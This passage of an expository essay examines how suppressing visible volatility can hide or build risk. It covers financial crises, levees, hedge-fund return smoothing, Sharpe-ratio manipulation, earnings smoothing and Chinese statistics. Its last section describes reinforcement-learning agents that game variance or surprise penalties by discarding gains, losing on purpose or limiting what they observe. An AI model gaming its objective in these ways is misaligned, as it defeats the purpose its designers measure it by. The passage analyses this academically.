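| 10% | 47% | 6.6% | 14.2% | 24.2 |
| 5% | 33% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 31.8 |
| 1% | 16% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 26.4 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 3.1 |

As the shocks get smaller, experts keep less of their own money in reserve. The highest endogenous risk therefore hardly changes, even when the shocks are a hundredth of their original size. This is the *volatility paradox*. The highest endogenous risk depends much more on how little the capital would be worth if experts had to sell all of it to households.

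The table does not support the idea, which the name can suggest, that calm makes an economy less safe overall. Halving exogenous risk from 10% to 5% also halves the time spent in crisis. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% leaves that time about the same, but crises start much sooner, so they must also be shorter. By that measure, a calmer environment in this example is never much worse than a more turbulent one, but it is a good deal less safe than someone would expect if they assumed that experts would keep their old buffers.

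The thinning of the buffers also depends on cheap borrowing. In another version of the model, lenders charge more to borrowers with higher leverage, adding one percentage point of interest for each unit of leverage above one. Experts' own money then covers about 71% of the capital in normal times, whether exogenous risk is 10% or 0.01%, so calm no longer leads them to borrow more. The extra interest covers lenders' cost of checking on borrowers who default. Contracts that let experts insure one another against individual losses can remove this extra interest. They make each expert safer but bring back the thin buffers, which makes a crisis for all of them more likely.

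### Two centuries of banking crises

*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) is the largest direct test of whether calm precedes crises. It compares share prices from 60 countries, from as early as 1800 up to 2010, with a record of 259 banking crises. Each year's volatility is the standard deviation of its twelve monthly returns, adjusted for inflation.

The same level of volatility may be low for one country or century and high for another. Danielsson and colleagues therefore estimated a slowly changing trend for each country and measured how far volatility was above or below it. Their trend is *one-sided*, so the trend value for 1925 uses only data up to 1925. A trend fitted to the whole record would let later events affect what counted as calm at the time.

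They then used the average of the previous five years to predict whether a crisis would begin, controlling for earlier crises, national income, inflation, changes in public debt, and the quality of political institutions. With these controls, volatility below the trend predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. Each percentage point below trend was associated with a 1.01-percentage-point increase in the yearly probability of a crisis. This is large compared with a typical rich country's 2.7% yearly chance of a banking crisis, or about one crisis every 37 years.

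The effect was weaker when they averaged over other periods, at 0.64 points for one year, 0.68 for two and 0.84 for ten. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, but eventually stop finding the calm unusual. A long calm also stops registering in their measure, because the trend gradually falls to meet the lower level of volatility. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a manager holds fluctuation down for decades.

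Low volatility was a moderately good warning sign of a crisis. Using it to rank a case in which a crisis began against one in which none did identifies the crisis case as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On data from an earlier study by Schularick and Taylor, the figure was 80% for low volatility alone and 85% when combined with credit growth.

Danielsson and colleagues also tested the middle of the chain, where calm leads to more borrowing. In 37 countries since the 1960s, credit tended to rise above its trend after years of low volatility. In 31 countries since the 1980s, the leverage of financial firms did too, even after allowing for the growth in lending. Each additional 1% that volatility was below its trend went with 0.73% more excess credit and 0.63% more excess leverage. These results make the chain more believable than a link between calm and crises alone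 would, but they cover only a small part of the two centuries.

### Where the link is weak

The relation does not hold in every period. Between 1800 and 1913, neither high nor low volatility had a significant link with banking crises. Danielsson and colleagues explain that few people owned shares then, most banks were partnerships, and many crises began with commodity prices. That is plausible, but the evidence for the theory still comes mainly from the last hundred years. They also found no significant link with a different list of crises, which covers 24 countries from 1967 to 2006. The original list gave no significant link for those countries and years either, so the reason is probably that the period is short and contains few crises.

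The study's evidence on high volatility is also less clear than its main conclusion suggests. High volatility did not significantly predict crises once the other factors were included, but the estimate was so imprecise that the effect could have been as large as that of low volatility. An earlier draft (Danielsson and colleagues, 2016) reported that both unusually high and unusually low volatility predicted crises.

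A further check grouped the crises into 48 episodes, so that a wave of crises across many countries would count only once. In the five years before an episode, volatility averaged about half a percentage point below trend. This gap is statistically significant but small, since volatility typically strays about 3 points from trend in either direction. Many crises must therefore have followed years that were not especially calm.

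Whether a period looks calm also depends on which quantity is measured. Brunnermeier and Sannikov cite the Great Moderation, when output fluctuated less than before, as consistent with their paradox. But in Danielsson and colleagues' data, average stock market volatility over roughly the same years, 1985 to 2006, was higher than in any of the earlier periods they compared.

### Prediction and cause

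Even if low volatility reliably predicted crises, that would not show that calm causes them. Suppose a government lifts restrictions on bank lending. Banks lend more, firms that would have failed stay in business, and share prices climb steadily. Some years later the bad loans come due. Low volatility would precede the crisis, but the new lending would have caused both, so making share prices more volatile would not prevent the crisis.

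Danielsson and colleagues tested some explanations of this kind and found that low volatility still predicted crises after they accounted for real interest rates and for credit relative to its trend. But they could not account for everything that calms markets and encourages lending, such as a widespread belief that the government will rescue failing banks. Even if volatility falls before lending rises, that doesn't prove that the calm caused the lending, because share prices reflect what investors expect. If investors foresee several years of easy credit, volatility may fall before the lending begins.

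Stronger evidence would come from volatility that changed for a reason unrelated to lending or the state of the economy. For example, a regulator might change how many past days some banks must use to calculate value-at-risk. Two banks with the same assets would then report different risks, and researchers could see whether the one with the lower figure borrowed more. This would separate the effect of measured calm from the effect of actual calm, which a stock market record cannot do.

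### Later studies and a contrary one

A later paper, *The impact of risk cycles on business cycles* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2023), examines economic growth in 73 countries since 1900. It uses a model of how people learn about risk from experience to estimate how risky the world seemed to them at each point. When risk seemed low, growth rose at first and later reversed. The reversal was larger if the calm lasted and credit grew excessively. When risk seemed high, growth fell, according to the researchers' summary for the Federal Reserve (2022). The pattern fits the proposed chain, but the same researchers produced both studies, and a reversal in growth is much milder than a banking crisis.

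*Tackling the volatility paradox* tests the theory with data on individual firms from 50 countries over more than 30 years. It measures how long a firm's losses keep raising risk in the rest of the financial system. This period was shorter before crises, during stock market booms, and when banks were taking more risk, and longer during crises and forced sales. Models of the volatility paradox predict these patterns, but the patterns concern how losses spread once they occur, so they are only indirect evidence that calm leads people to take more risk.

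However, a study of stock market bubbles, reported in Institutional Investor's *Should investors be worried about low volatility*, found that volatility was not a reliable sign that a bubble was mature or about to burst. Most of the bubbles it examined ended without a rise in volatility beforehand. Volatility rose first in 14 cases, including the technology bubble of 2000 and the American stock market before the 2008 crisis.

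These findings are stronger evidence against using volatility to time a crash than against Minsky. A banking crisis differs from a fall in share prices, and the proposed chain of events takes years. Danielsson and colleagues write in a 2018 note for the Federal Reserve that a crisis comes long after low volatility, because banks must first make risky loans and borrowers must then default on them. Volatility could therefore be low while banks are making the loans and high just before the crash.

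The delay makes the theory difficult to use. In the second quarter of 2017, volatility was below its historical average in most asset classes worldwide, and the Office of Financial Research's *The Volatility Paradox* (2017) warned that some institutional investors had responded by increasing their leverage. The warning gave supervisors a reason to examine those investors' debts, but they could not tell from the volatility whether trouble was one year away or ten.

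### The levee effect

Flood protection can also lead people to take more risk. People build on the land behind a levee because it stays dry for years, so a flood that overtops the levee reaches more houses than it would have without the levee. Geographers call this the *levee effect*.

Suppose a town has 100 houses on a flood plain. In 9% of years a small flood does $20,000 of damage to each house, and in 1% of years a large flood does $200,000 of damage to each. The town then builds a levee that stops only the small floods.

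| | Average damage per year | Damage in a large flood |
|---|---|---|
| No levee, 100 houses | $380,000 | $20 million |
| Levee, 100 houses | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Levee, 190 houses | $380,000 | $38 million |
| Levee, 300 houses | $600,000 | $60 million |

The levee nearly halves the average damage if the town stays the same size. Once the town has more than 190 houses, the average damage is higher than it was without the levee. This is like the bank case in which everyday movements become smaller but rare shocks do not, except that nobody needs to calculate a limit, because a family deciding whether to build can see that the land has been dry.

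The levee raised the town's chance of going thirty years without a flood from 4% to 74%. An insurer who knew the true risks would have charged each house an average of $3,800 a year before the levee and would charge $2,000 now, to cover the large flood. But someone who judged from thirty dry years would think the land cost nothing to insure. If every household had to pay the $2,000, fewer might build there, much as the extra interest in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model kept experts from borrowing more.

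The levee can be worth building even if it leads to more damage. Families who know the risk may still think living near their work is worth $2,000 a year, and the town may be better off with 300 houses and an occasional disaster than with 100 houses and frequent small floods. The levee does harm when people build only because they don't understand the risk, or when other people have to pay for the damage.

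To measure the effect, researchers would have to find out how many of the extra houses people built because of the levee. Authorities tend to protect places that are already growing, so a town with a levee might have reached 300 houses without it. Comparing the town with similar unprotected land nearby would help, but the comparison would also need to include large floods, because over any thirty years about three quarters of towns like this one would record no damage behind their levees, however much people had built there.

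## How reported numbers are smoothed while the risk remains

A levee does keep small floods out of the town, but people who report financial results can make the record just as calm without reducing the underlying risk. They can average the results, which spreads each gain or loss over several reports and changes only the record. They can change the risk itself by trading many small losses for a rare large one that may not occur for years. Or they can keep a figure steady in ways that make the firm poorer, such as postponing repairs in a bad quarter.

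### Averaging the returns

Investors often grade a fund by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average return above the interest on a safe asset, divided by its volatility. A manager can improve this ratio by earning more or by reporting less volatility.

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, model a fund whose reported return mixes the true returns of the current month and earlier ones. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reported return is

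*R*°(*t*) = 0.5*R*(*t*) + 0.3*R*(*t* − 1) + 0.2*R*(*t* − 2).

The weights add up to one, so every gain and loss eventually enters the record and the average return is correct. But if the true returns are independent with variance σ², the reported variance is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04)σ², or 0.38σ². Reported volatility is therefore 62% of the true figure, and the reported Sharpe ratio is 1.6 times the true one. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5 would report 0.8, and a bank that used the reported volatility to apply its value-at-risk limit could hold 1.6 times as much of the fund as the true volatility would allow.

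Averaging reduces the power of the fastest swings to 16% of its true value and leaves that of the slowest unchanged, whereas the sluice-gate rule enlarged the slow swings. Bode's constraint doesn't apply here because the manager can alter how the current month's shock enters the record.

The averaging also makes successive reports correlated, because they share some of the same true returns. Their covariance is (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3)σ², or 0.21σ², and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 0.55 between one month's report and the next. Reports two months apart have a correlation of 0.26, and those further apart have none. In five years of monthly data, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.13 in either direction, so 0.55 would stand out clearly.

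An investor can undo most of the error by measuring volatility over longer periods. With yearly returns, nearly all the instalments of a loss fall within the same year, so the reported volatility is 97% of the true figure. The usual shortcut, multiplying monthly volatility by the square root of twelve, would give 62% of the true figure.

A high correlation between successive reported returns does not prove that the manager is dishonest. Getmansky and colleagues considered several possible causes and concluded that the most likely is illiquidity, which means the fund owns assets that rarely trade and have no up-to-date price. A manager who values a bond at its last sale, three weeks ago, will produce smooth returns without intending to. The correction assumes that the true returns are independent. This is reasonable for actively traded shares, because traders would exploit any predictable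 pattern, but less certain for assets that can't be traded quickly. If the true returns on those assets are also correlated, the correction will overstate the risk.

Even averaging done in good faith can transfer money between investors. Suppose a fund has 100 shares worth $100 each, and its assets lose 10% in a month. The fund reports a loss of 5%, so each share is reported at $95 but is really worth $90. If the owners of 25 shares cash out at $95, the fund pays them $2,375 and has $6,625 left for the other 75 shares, or about $88 each. The investors who stayed have lost almost 12% instead of 10%, and the difference went to those who left.

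### Companies and loans without a market price

Private equity funds buy whole companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, so appraisers have to estimate their value, typically once a quarter. An appraiser who starts from the last estimate and is wary of large revisions will average the returns much as in the model above. Suppose each new estimate closes 40% of the gap between the old estimate and the true value. If the true quarterly returns are independent, the variance of the reported returns is 0.4/(2 − 0.4), or a quarter, of the true variance. A fund whose companies are as volatile as listed shares, at 20% a year, would seem to have a volatility of 10%.

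If share prices then fall by 20% in one quarter and stay there, the fund reports a loss of 8 points in that quarter and a further 4.8, 2.9 and 1.7 points in the next three. After a year, 2.6 points of the loss are still unreported. Someone who compared the fund with the stock market quarter by quarter would conclude that it falls by only 0.4% for every 1% that shares fall. Adding up the fund's responses over the following quarters would bring the estimate close to 1%.

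If a pension fund records one investment at market prices and another at appraised values, the appraised one will look better even when the underlying businesses are identical. Quarterly prices may hardly matter to a fund that has committed its money for ten years, and prices in a panic may be a poor guide to what a company will eventually earn. These are reasonable arguments for using appraised values, but they apply equally to listed shares that the fund intends to hold for ten years. The gap between the appraised value and the market price becomes a real loss for anyone who has to sell early or has borrowed against the appraised value.

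Sale prices can help show whether appraisals lag the market. If they do, companies sold after a fall in the market should fetch less than their last valuation, and those sold after a rise should fetch more. But managers choose which companies to sell. If they hold on to those that would sell for less than their valuations, the recorded sales will make the valuations look more accurate than they are.

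Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, can produce an even smoother record. Suppose a fund values each loan at 100 until the borrower misses a payment, and then at 60. In a downturn, the chance that a borrower defaults within the year rises from 2% to 10%. The expected loss over that year rises by 0.08 × 40, or about 3 points, so a buyer would immediately pay at least that much less for the loan. The fund reports no change until borrowers default. It can delay the write-down further by letting a struggling company add the interest to its debt. The company then avoids missing a payment, but it becomes what Minsky called a Ponzi borrower.

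The test for serial correlation does not work for a fund like this. If the reported return is the same every month, like the reading from the jammed sensor, there is no variation to analyse, so the investor has to look at the borrowers instead. Rising debts and shrinking interest payments would show that the borrowers are under financial strain.

### Trading small losses for a rare large one

An accurate record can also be misleading. A manager whose pay depends on her Sharpe ratio can raise the ratio by changing the pattern of her fund's returns, which is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

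An unusually good year can lower a fund's Sharpe ratio because it adds to volatility. Suppose a fund's return above the safe rate is −10% in three years out of ten, 10% in six, and 80% in one. Its average is 11%, its volatility 24.7%, and its Sharpe ratio 0.45. If the manager gave away 50 of the 80 percentage points in the best year, the average would drop to 6% and the volatility to 12%, so the ratio would rise to 0.50, even though her investors would earn less that year and no more in any other.

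In practice she would sell the gains instead of giving them away. A *call option* pays its buyer for any rise in a share above a set price, and a *put option* pays its buyer for any fall below a set price. A fund that sells both collects a premium immediately, but it gives up its best outcomes and makes its worst ones worse.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which combination of options gives the highest expected Sharpe ratio. The best pattern of returns has a cap on gains and a fat tail of losses. A short argument explains why. For each possible state of the economy, let *m* be the price today of a dollar paid in that state, divided by the state's probability. People value a dollar most when they are poor, so *m* is high in a crash and close to zero in a boom. Ignoring interest, the average of *m* is 1. If *x* is the profit on a position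 that costs nothing to enter, market prices require that

E[*mx*] = 0.

To maximise the Sharpe ratio, we look for the *x* with the lowest variance for a given average profit. Minimising E[*x*²] under these two conditions gives

*x* = *a* − *bm*,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Since *m* cannot be negative, the profit can never exceed *a*. But *m* can become very large in a crash, and the loss then grows in proportion. The best-scoring fund is therefore one that insures other people against disasters.

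Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, showed how good such a fund can look by inventing one, Capital Decimation Partners, that did little except sell put options. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999 without a losing year, while the same sum in the S&P 500 index of American shares would have grown to $367 million. A severe enough crash would have ruined the fund, but none happened in those eight years.

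A record of that length could not show whether the fund was worth owning. Suppose a simpler fund has a 99% chance each month of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its expected return is slightly below zero, but it has a 38% chance of lasting eight years (0.99⁹⁶). If it does, its record will show a gain of 160% and no volatility. If a hundred managers each start such a fund, about 38 will have a perfect record after eight years, and their investors may believe those managers are skilled.

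The available data make the problem worse, because few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed. Someone who looked up the hundred funds after eight years would find only the 38 successes. Lo also calculated the effect of picking the best performer when every fund has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Under his assumptions, the best of five funds would be expected to show a ratio of 1.16 by chance alone, and the best of thirty 2.04. The same effect misled the authority looking for its calmest pond. It weakens as the record gets longer, but even a long record may not include a rare loss.

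Lo worked out how long a record would have to be. If an event has a probability *p* of happening in any year, the share of years in which it happens, over *T* years, has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). For an event with a true probability of 5%, reducing that error to one percentage point requires

*T* = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years.

Analysts need less data if they assume that returns are normally distributed, because they then have to estimate only the average and the variance. But that assumption is badly wrong for a fund that sells options, and hedge-fund returns in general have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

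Asking how much a portfolio could lose under specific market conditions is more informative. In one of Lo's examples, a portfolio's value-at-risk for the coming week is $10 million overall, but it might be $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more and $1 million otherwise. An investor can use the fund's list of holdings to work out what it would lose in a large fall, even if no such fall has happened since the fund opened. Jorion (2018), in *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, also uses Lo's invented fund in arguing that risk systems based on past returns are inexpensive and easy to run, but can miss hidden risks, are very slow to reflect a change in a manager's strategy, and are of almost no use for a new fund.

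Selling options is legitimate and has paid well on average. *Option Strategies* cites a study by Coval and Shumway of selling *straddles* on the S&P 500. A straddle is a put and a call at the same strike price, and its seller loses if the market moves far in either direction. Selling them earned 3.15% a week with a volatility of 19% a week, for a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.19, more than twice that of the stock market. Much of this return is presumably what buyers pay for protection, as with insurance. The seller can't tell from the ratio how much of the premium is needed to cover a loss that hasn't occurred yet. After very large losses, the hedge-fund manager Victor Niederhoffer wrote to his investors, "We were successful for a long time," in a letter that *Option Strategies* also reproduces.

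*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) shows that managers can substantially inflate popular performance measures even when trading is expensive. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a measure exists that managers cannot manipulate. This measure resembles the average of a *power utility function*, which gives a loss more weight than an equal gain but always scores a larger gain higher than a smaller one.

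One such function is −1/(1 + *r*)², where *r* is the year's return. For the fund with the 80% year, we average the function over the ten years and find the steady return that would give the same average. That return is 5.6% if the manager keeps the whole gain and 4.0% if she gives away 50 points, so giving away the gain lowers her score on this measure, whereas it raised her Sharpe ratio. But the measure is still calculated from past returns, so a fund that has sold insurance against a crash will score well until the crash arrives. The scores reflect that risk only on average, over many funds or a very long time.

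### Giving up value for steady earnings

Company executives also report to people who reward steady results. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed American finance executives and found that 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings.

Graham and colleagues emailed the survey to 3,174 members of an executives' organisation, and 267 replied. They also left paper copies on the chairs at a New York conference in November 2003, where another 134 people, about a fifth of those attending, filled one in. The answers came from 401 firms, and the overall response rate was 10.4%, which is normal for surveys of this kind. They also interviewed 20 executives in depth.

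The 78% figure is easy to overstate. Graham and colleagues write in their abstract that these executives admit to sacrificing value, but in their introduction they write only that the executives *would* sacrifice it, which is a weaker claim. Nine out of ten people who received the survey did not answer, and those who did may differ from the rest. Graham and colleagues also warn that surveys measure beliefs, which may not match actions, and that executives may repeat what they learned in business school. Still, few people would invent an admission this unflattering, so the willingness to sacrifice value is probably real even if the percentage is uncertain.

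Executives were more reluctant to adjust the accounts, even within the rules. Graham and colleagues suggest this was because of the stigma attached to accounting fraud after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. If so, stricter attitudes to accounting may have led firms to smooth their numbers through actions that damage the business, rather than through accounting adjustments that leave it intact.

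A hypothetical firm is about to report a profit of $98 million when analysts expect $100 million. It meets the forecast by postponing $2 million of repairs, which will cost $3 million next year. That alone makes the firm about $1 million poorer. If next year's profit would only just meet the forecast without that cost, the firm will be $3 million short. Postponing another $3 million of repairs to close that gap adds $4.5 million to the following year's costs. If this continues, the firm has to find about $15 million five years after the first delay, though its reported profits have stayed steady. When it runs out of repairs to postpone, the whole gap appears in its reported profit at once.

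Investors seem to allow for smoothing. Share prices can fall sharply when a firm misses its forecast by a cent or two per share. Graham and colleagues explain that the market assumes most firms can "find the money". A firm that can't find even one cent may therefore have a serious hidden problem. Because smoothing has made small misses alarming, every firm has a stronger reason to smooth.

Most of the executives thought they were making the right choice. They believed that investors see volatile earnings as riskier and demand a higher return for holding the shares, and that the turmoil after a bad surprise would cost more than the sacrifice. Graham and colleagues accept that their choice may be the best response to a market that overreacts. A single firm that stopped smoothing would suffer, even if all firms would be better off without the practice.

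*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by the same researchers, claims that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the time. That is plausible, since the practice is far more common than fraud. But what executives say they are willing to do is weak evidence of how much money shareholders lost.

### When smoothing adds information

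Some accountants argue that investors can learn more from smooth earnings than from volatile ones, because managers know more about the business than outsiders do. Suppose a firm's profit has a lasting part and a one-off part, such as the cost of a lawsuit. The two are independent and each has a variance of 1, so total profit has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.71 with the lasting part. A manager who can distinguish the two could spread the one-off part over many years. The variance of reported profit would then fall to about 1, and investors could infer the lasting part from it almost exactly.

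A dishonest manager could instead hide the lasting part and report the one-off part. The variance would also fall to 1, but the report would contain no information about the future. Researchers therefore can't tell the two managers apart by low variance and have to look at what happens to the firms afterwards.

Tucker and Zarowin (2005), in *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?*, used share prices to do this. They studied *accruals*, accounting entries that record income or costs in a different period from the one in which cash changes hands. Some accruals are discretionary, because they depend on the manager's judgement. If these tend to move in the opposite direction from the firm's other earnings, the firm is smoothing. Tucker and Zarowin found that changes in the share prices of firms that smoothed more contained more information about their future earnings.

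If a firm also smooths its future earnings, they will be easier to predict for that reason alone, and the share price will seem better informed than it is. Tucker and Zarowin addressed this problem by controlling for how variable future earnings were, and by separating earnings into accruals and cash flows, which are harder to smooth with accounting entries. The result held in both checks, but it is still a correlation and depends on estimating which accruals are discretionary. Graham and colleagues point out that good measures of earnings management are not easy to develop, and that researchers have discussed the difficulties at length.

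According to Choi et al. (2019), comparisons between countries suggest that insiders smooth earnings for their own benefit, while American studies find that smoothing makes earnings more informative. Both could be right, since a larger share of smoothing may be honest where courts, auditors and investors can punish managers for hiding a lasting decline.

*Do Smoothing Activities Indicate Higher or Lower Financial Reporting Quality?* (2017) examined restatements, which are corrections a firm has to make to accounts it has already published. It found no significant relation between earnings smoothing and restatements, but firms that used accruals to smooth their tax rates were less likely to restate. This is mildly encouraging, though a restatement happens only when somebody discovers the error, so successful concealment would also keep restatements low.

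All of this evidence concerns accounting entries. It does not justify postponing repairs, because a manager can share what she knows about the future without damaging the firm.

### China's growth and inflation

Governments publish figures that outsiders find even harder to check. China's official statistics showed remarkably stable growth and inflation for many years. According to the American Economic Association, a senior Chinese official told an ambassador in 2007 that the national output figures were "man-made" and that he preferred indicators such as rail freight.

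*Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, 2016) uses Chinese households' purchases to estimate how fast their real incomes grew. As families become richer, they spend a smaller share of their budget on necessities such as grain and a larger share on luxuries such as eating out. Economists call the relation between income and a budget share an *Engel curve*. Researchers can estimate how steep the curve is by comparing richer and poorer families at the same time, then use it to infer income growth from changes in how the average family divides its budget.

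Suppose average household spending rises by 15% in a year and official inflation is 5%, which implies real growth of about 10%. The Engel curve predicts how far the share spent on grain should fall if families became 10% richer. If it falls only half as far, and changes in the relative price of grain do not explain the difference, real growth was probably about 5%, so inflation was probably about 10%. Because total spending is known, understating inflation means overstating real growth, and vice versa.

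Nakamura and colleagues found errors in both directions. In the 1990s, when inflation was low, the official figures overstated it and understated consumption growth. Official inflation rose in the 2000s but was still below true inflation, and the official figures overstated growth. A government that only wanted to look successful would have had no reason to understate growth in the 1990s. The pattern fits smoothing better than a consistent attempt to look good, though it doesn't show whether officials smoothed the figures deliberately or used poor methods.

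The estimates depend on tastes staying the same. If Chinese families began eating out more because more restaurants opened nearby, the method would wrongly count this as rising income. To guard against such errors, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the estimates within categories, using grain as a share of food spending and garments as a share of clothing spending, and found similar patterns. A change in taste could produce that result only if it distorted several unrelated kinds of spending in the same way.

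Household budgets are also useful as a check because nobody was judging officials by how much grain families bought. Rail freight was useful to the official in 2007 for the same reason. It would become less useful if his superiors began to reward steady freight figures, or if the economy shifted from coal and steel to services that don't use rail freight.

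## What learning agents do when fluctuation is penalised

Officials and fund managers may smooth a record for several reasons at once. Researchers can isolate one reason by penalising fluctuation in a computer program's objective and observing what the program does. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring more reward.

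Suppose an agent's score is its average winnings minus 0.2 times their variance. It plays a game that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and it can throw away any part of what it wins. If it keeps everything, its average is 5 and the variance is 25, so it scores 5 − 0.2 × 25 = 0. If it throws away 5 whenever it wins 10, the average falls to 2.5 and the variance to 6.25, so its score rises to 1.25 even though it keeps half as much on average and does no better in either outcome.

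No other amount would score higher. If the agent keeps *k* of the 10, its score is *k*/2 − 0.05*k*², which peaks at *k* = 5. In general, if λ is the weight on variance, adding a little to an outcome *x* that has probability *p* changes the score by

*p*[1 − 2λ(*x* − mean)]

for each unit added. This is negative for any outcome more than 1/(2λ) above the average, which is 2.5 here. Variance counts a good surprise just as heavily as a bad one, so a large enough gain lowers the score. The fund that raised its Sharpe ratio by giving away part of its 80% year had the same incentive.

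When an agent gives up a large gain to reduce fluctuation, the harm depends on what happens to that gain. A fishery that forgoes an unusually large catch leaves the fish in the water, where they may breed. In the Barents Sea simulations, however, the spared adult cod ate more of the young.

### Losing on purpose

An agent that makes several choices in a row can also lower its variance by following good luck with deliberate losses, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. In one of their examples, the agent can stop immediately with nothing, or take a first payment that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and then choose a second payment of 0 or 1. If the total must have zero variance, the agent can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that it always ends with 1. Choosing 1 every time would give it a total of 1 or 2, an average of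 1.5.

After a first payment of 1, no uncertainty remains, so an agent that reconsidered then would take the second payment too. Refusing it makes sense only because of what would have happened after a first payment of 0. Standard planning methods work backwards from the last decision and ignore outcomes that did not occur, so they cannot find this plan. An agent that doesn't track its winnings cannot follow the plan, so it has to decline the game and earn nothing.

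In another of their examples, the process ends immediately with nothing half the time. Otherwise the agent makes a series of choices, each between gaining and losing a fixed amount. If the amounts are 3, 5 and 8, it could gain 16, but to have zero variance it must end with nothing here too, for instance by gaining 3 and 5 and losing 8. Finding such a combination means dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every long list. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to prove that the general problem is just as hard. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that researchers still had no efficient approach for a fixed number of steps.

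These examples penalise the variance of the total reward. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) instead penalises *steady-state variance*, which is how much the reward fluctuates from step to step in the long run. Reducing one can increase the other, as when an agent cancels an early gain with a later loss, which makes its total steadier but its rewards more uneven from step to step.

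### Money in the investor's pocket

Investors do better to withdraw money from a portfolio than to destroy it, because they still own what they withdraw. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, discusses a finding by Cui et al. (2012) that, in some markets, investors who trade over several periods and want the best Sharpe ratio can withdraw money without lowering the ratio of what remains. The withdrawn money is then no longer part of the portfolio being evaluated.

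Černý proves that whenever investors can withdraw money without lowering the best possible ratio, they can also withdraw it in a way that raises the ratio. This opportunity exists only if the best portfolio sometimes gains so much that a further gain would lower the score. In a standard model where share prices move continuously, that never happens.

Cui et al. connected the effect with the inconsistency in the two-payment game, where a plan that looks best at the start no longer looks best halfway through. Černý considers the connection accidental. He obtains the same effect from an investor who values wealth *x* at *x* − *x*²/2 and whose plans are consistent over time. This value falls once *x* exceeds 1, so the investor would rather not have more than that. The effect therefore comes from a score that can fall when someone gains money, and such a score can be repaired. Its *monotone* version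 gives each gamble the highest score the agent could reach by discarding the right amount. In the game with 0 or 10, keeping everything then scores 1.25, the same as discarding half, so the agent has no reason to discard anything.

### Agents that avoid surprise

Penalising fluctuation doesn't always produce waste. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was to find their surroundings familiar. Each agent keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to see each possible state of its world, based on what it has seen so far in the current run. Its reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of that state's estimated probability. *Surprise* is the same quantity with the sign reversed. If the agent observes one number that follows a normal distribution with variance *v*, its average surprise is at best

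½ ln(2π*ev*),

so an agent that minimises surprise also minimises variance.

Agents penalised for fluctuation learned several skills. In the video game Tetris, blocks fall at random and pile up unless the player completes rows, which then disappear. The agent can keep returning to a nearly empty board, and after long training it played almost perfectly, as well as an agent penalised for losing. In a shooting game, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that began by sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. By contrast, agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks or jumped off the cliff.

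Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they become disordered if the agent does nothing. To measure how they differ from more stable worlds, the researchers used *entropy*, which is average surprise. In Tetris, the surprise-avoiding agent's entropy was 11.9 below that of an agent acting at random, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it, because random play already produced nearly as much disorder as the game could. In the maze game Berzerk, the figures were 2.9 below and 17.2 above, so an agent could keep its world predictable by doing almost nothing. The researchers expected their method to do poorly in most games like Berzerk. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later proposed an agent that learns whether to seek or avoid surprise, depending on which lets it change its surroundings more than random behaviour would.

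Even in a disturbed world, the agents learned useful behaviour only because the familiar states happened to be good ones. When Berseth and colleagues initialised an agent's memory with a picture of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent built something like a checkerboard. They acknowledge that an agent's behaviour depends strongly on what it can observe. An agent in changing weather could reduce its surprise by building a shelter or by wearing a blindfold. If every reading is the same, as with the jammed sensor in the pond, *v* is zero and the reward has no upper limit.

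Reducing surprise can also require accepting more of it at first. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a maze with a safe room on the far side, and the doors to that room moved between runs. The best policy was to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on and much less later. The agents explored too little to find the safe room, and learned this policy only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

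### The dark room

The debate about surprise in living things predates these agents. The *free-energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms act to keep surprise low. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* sums up the idea as "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises". Critics reply that the best way to do this would be to stay in a dark room. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, says that this would "smooth things out" but is a biological dead end, so perception and action must be for something more.

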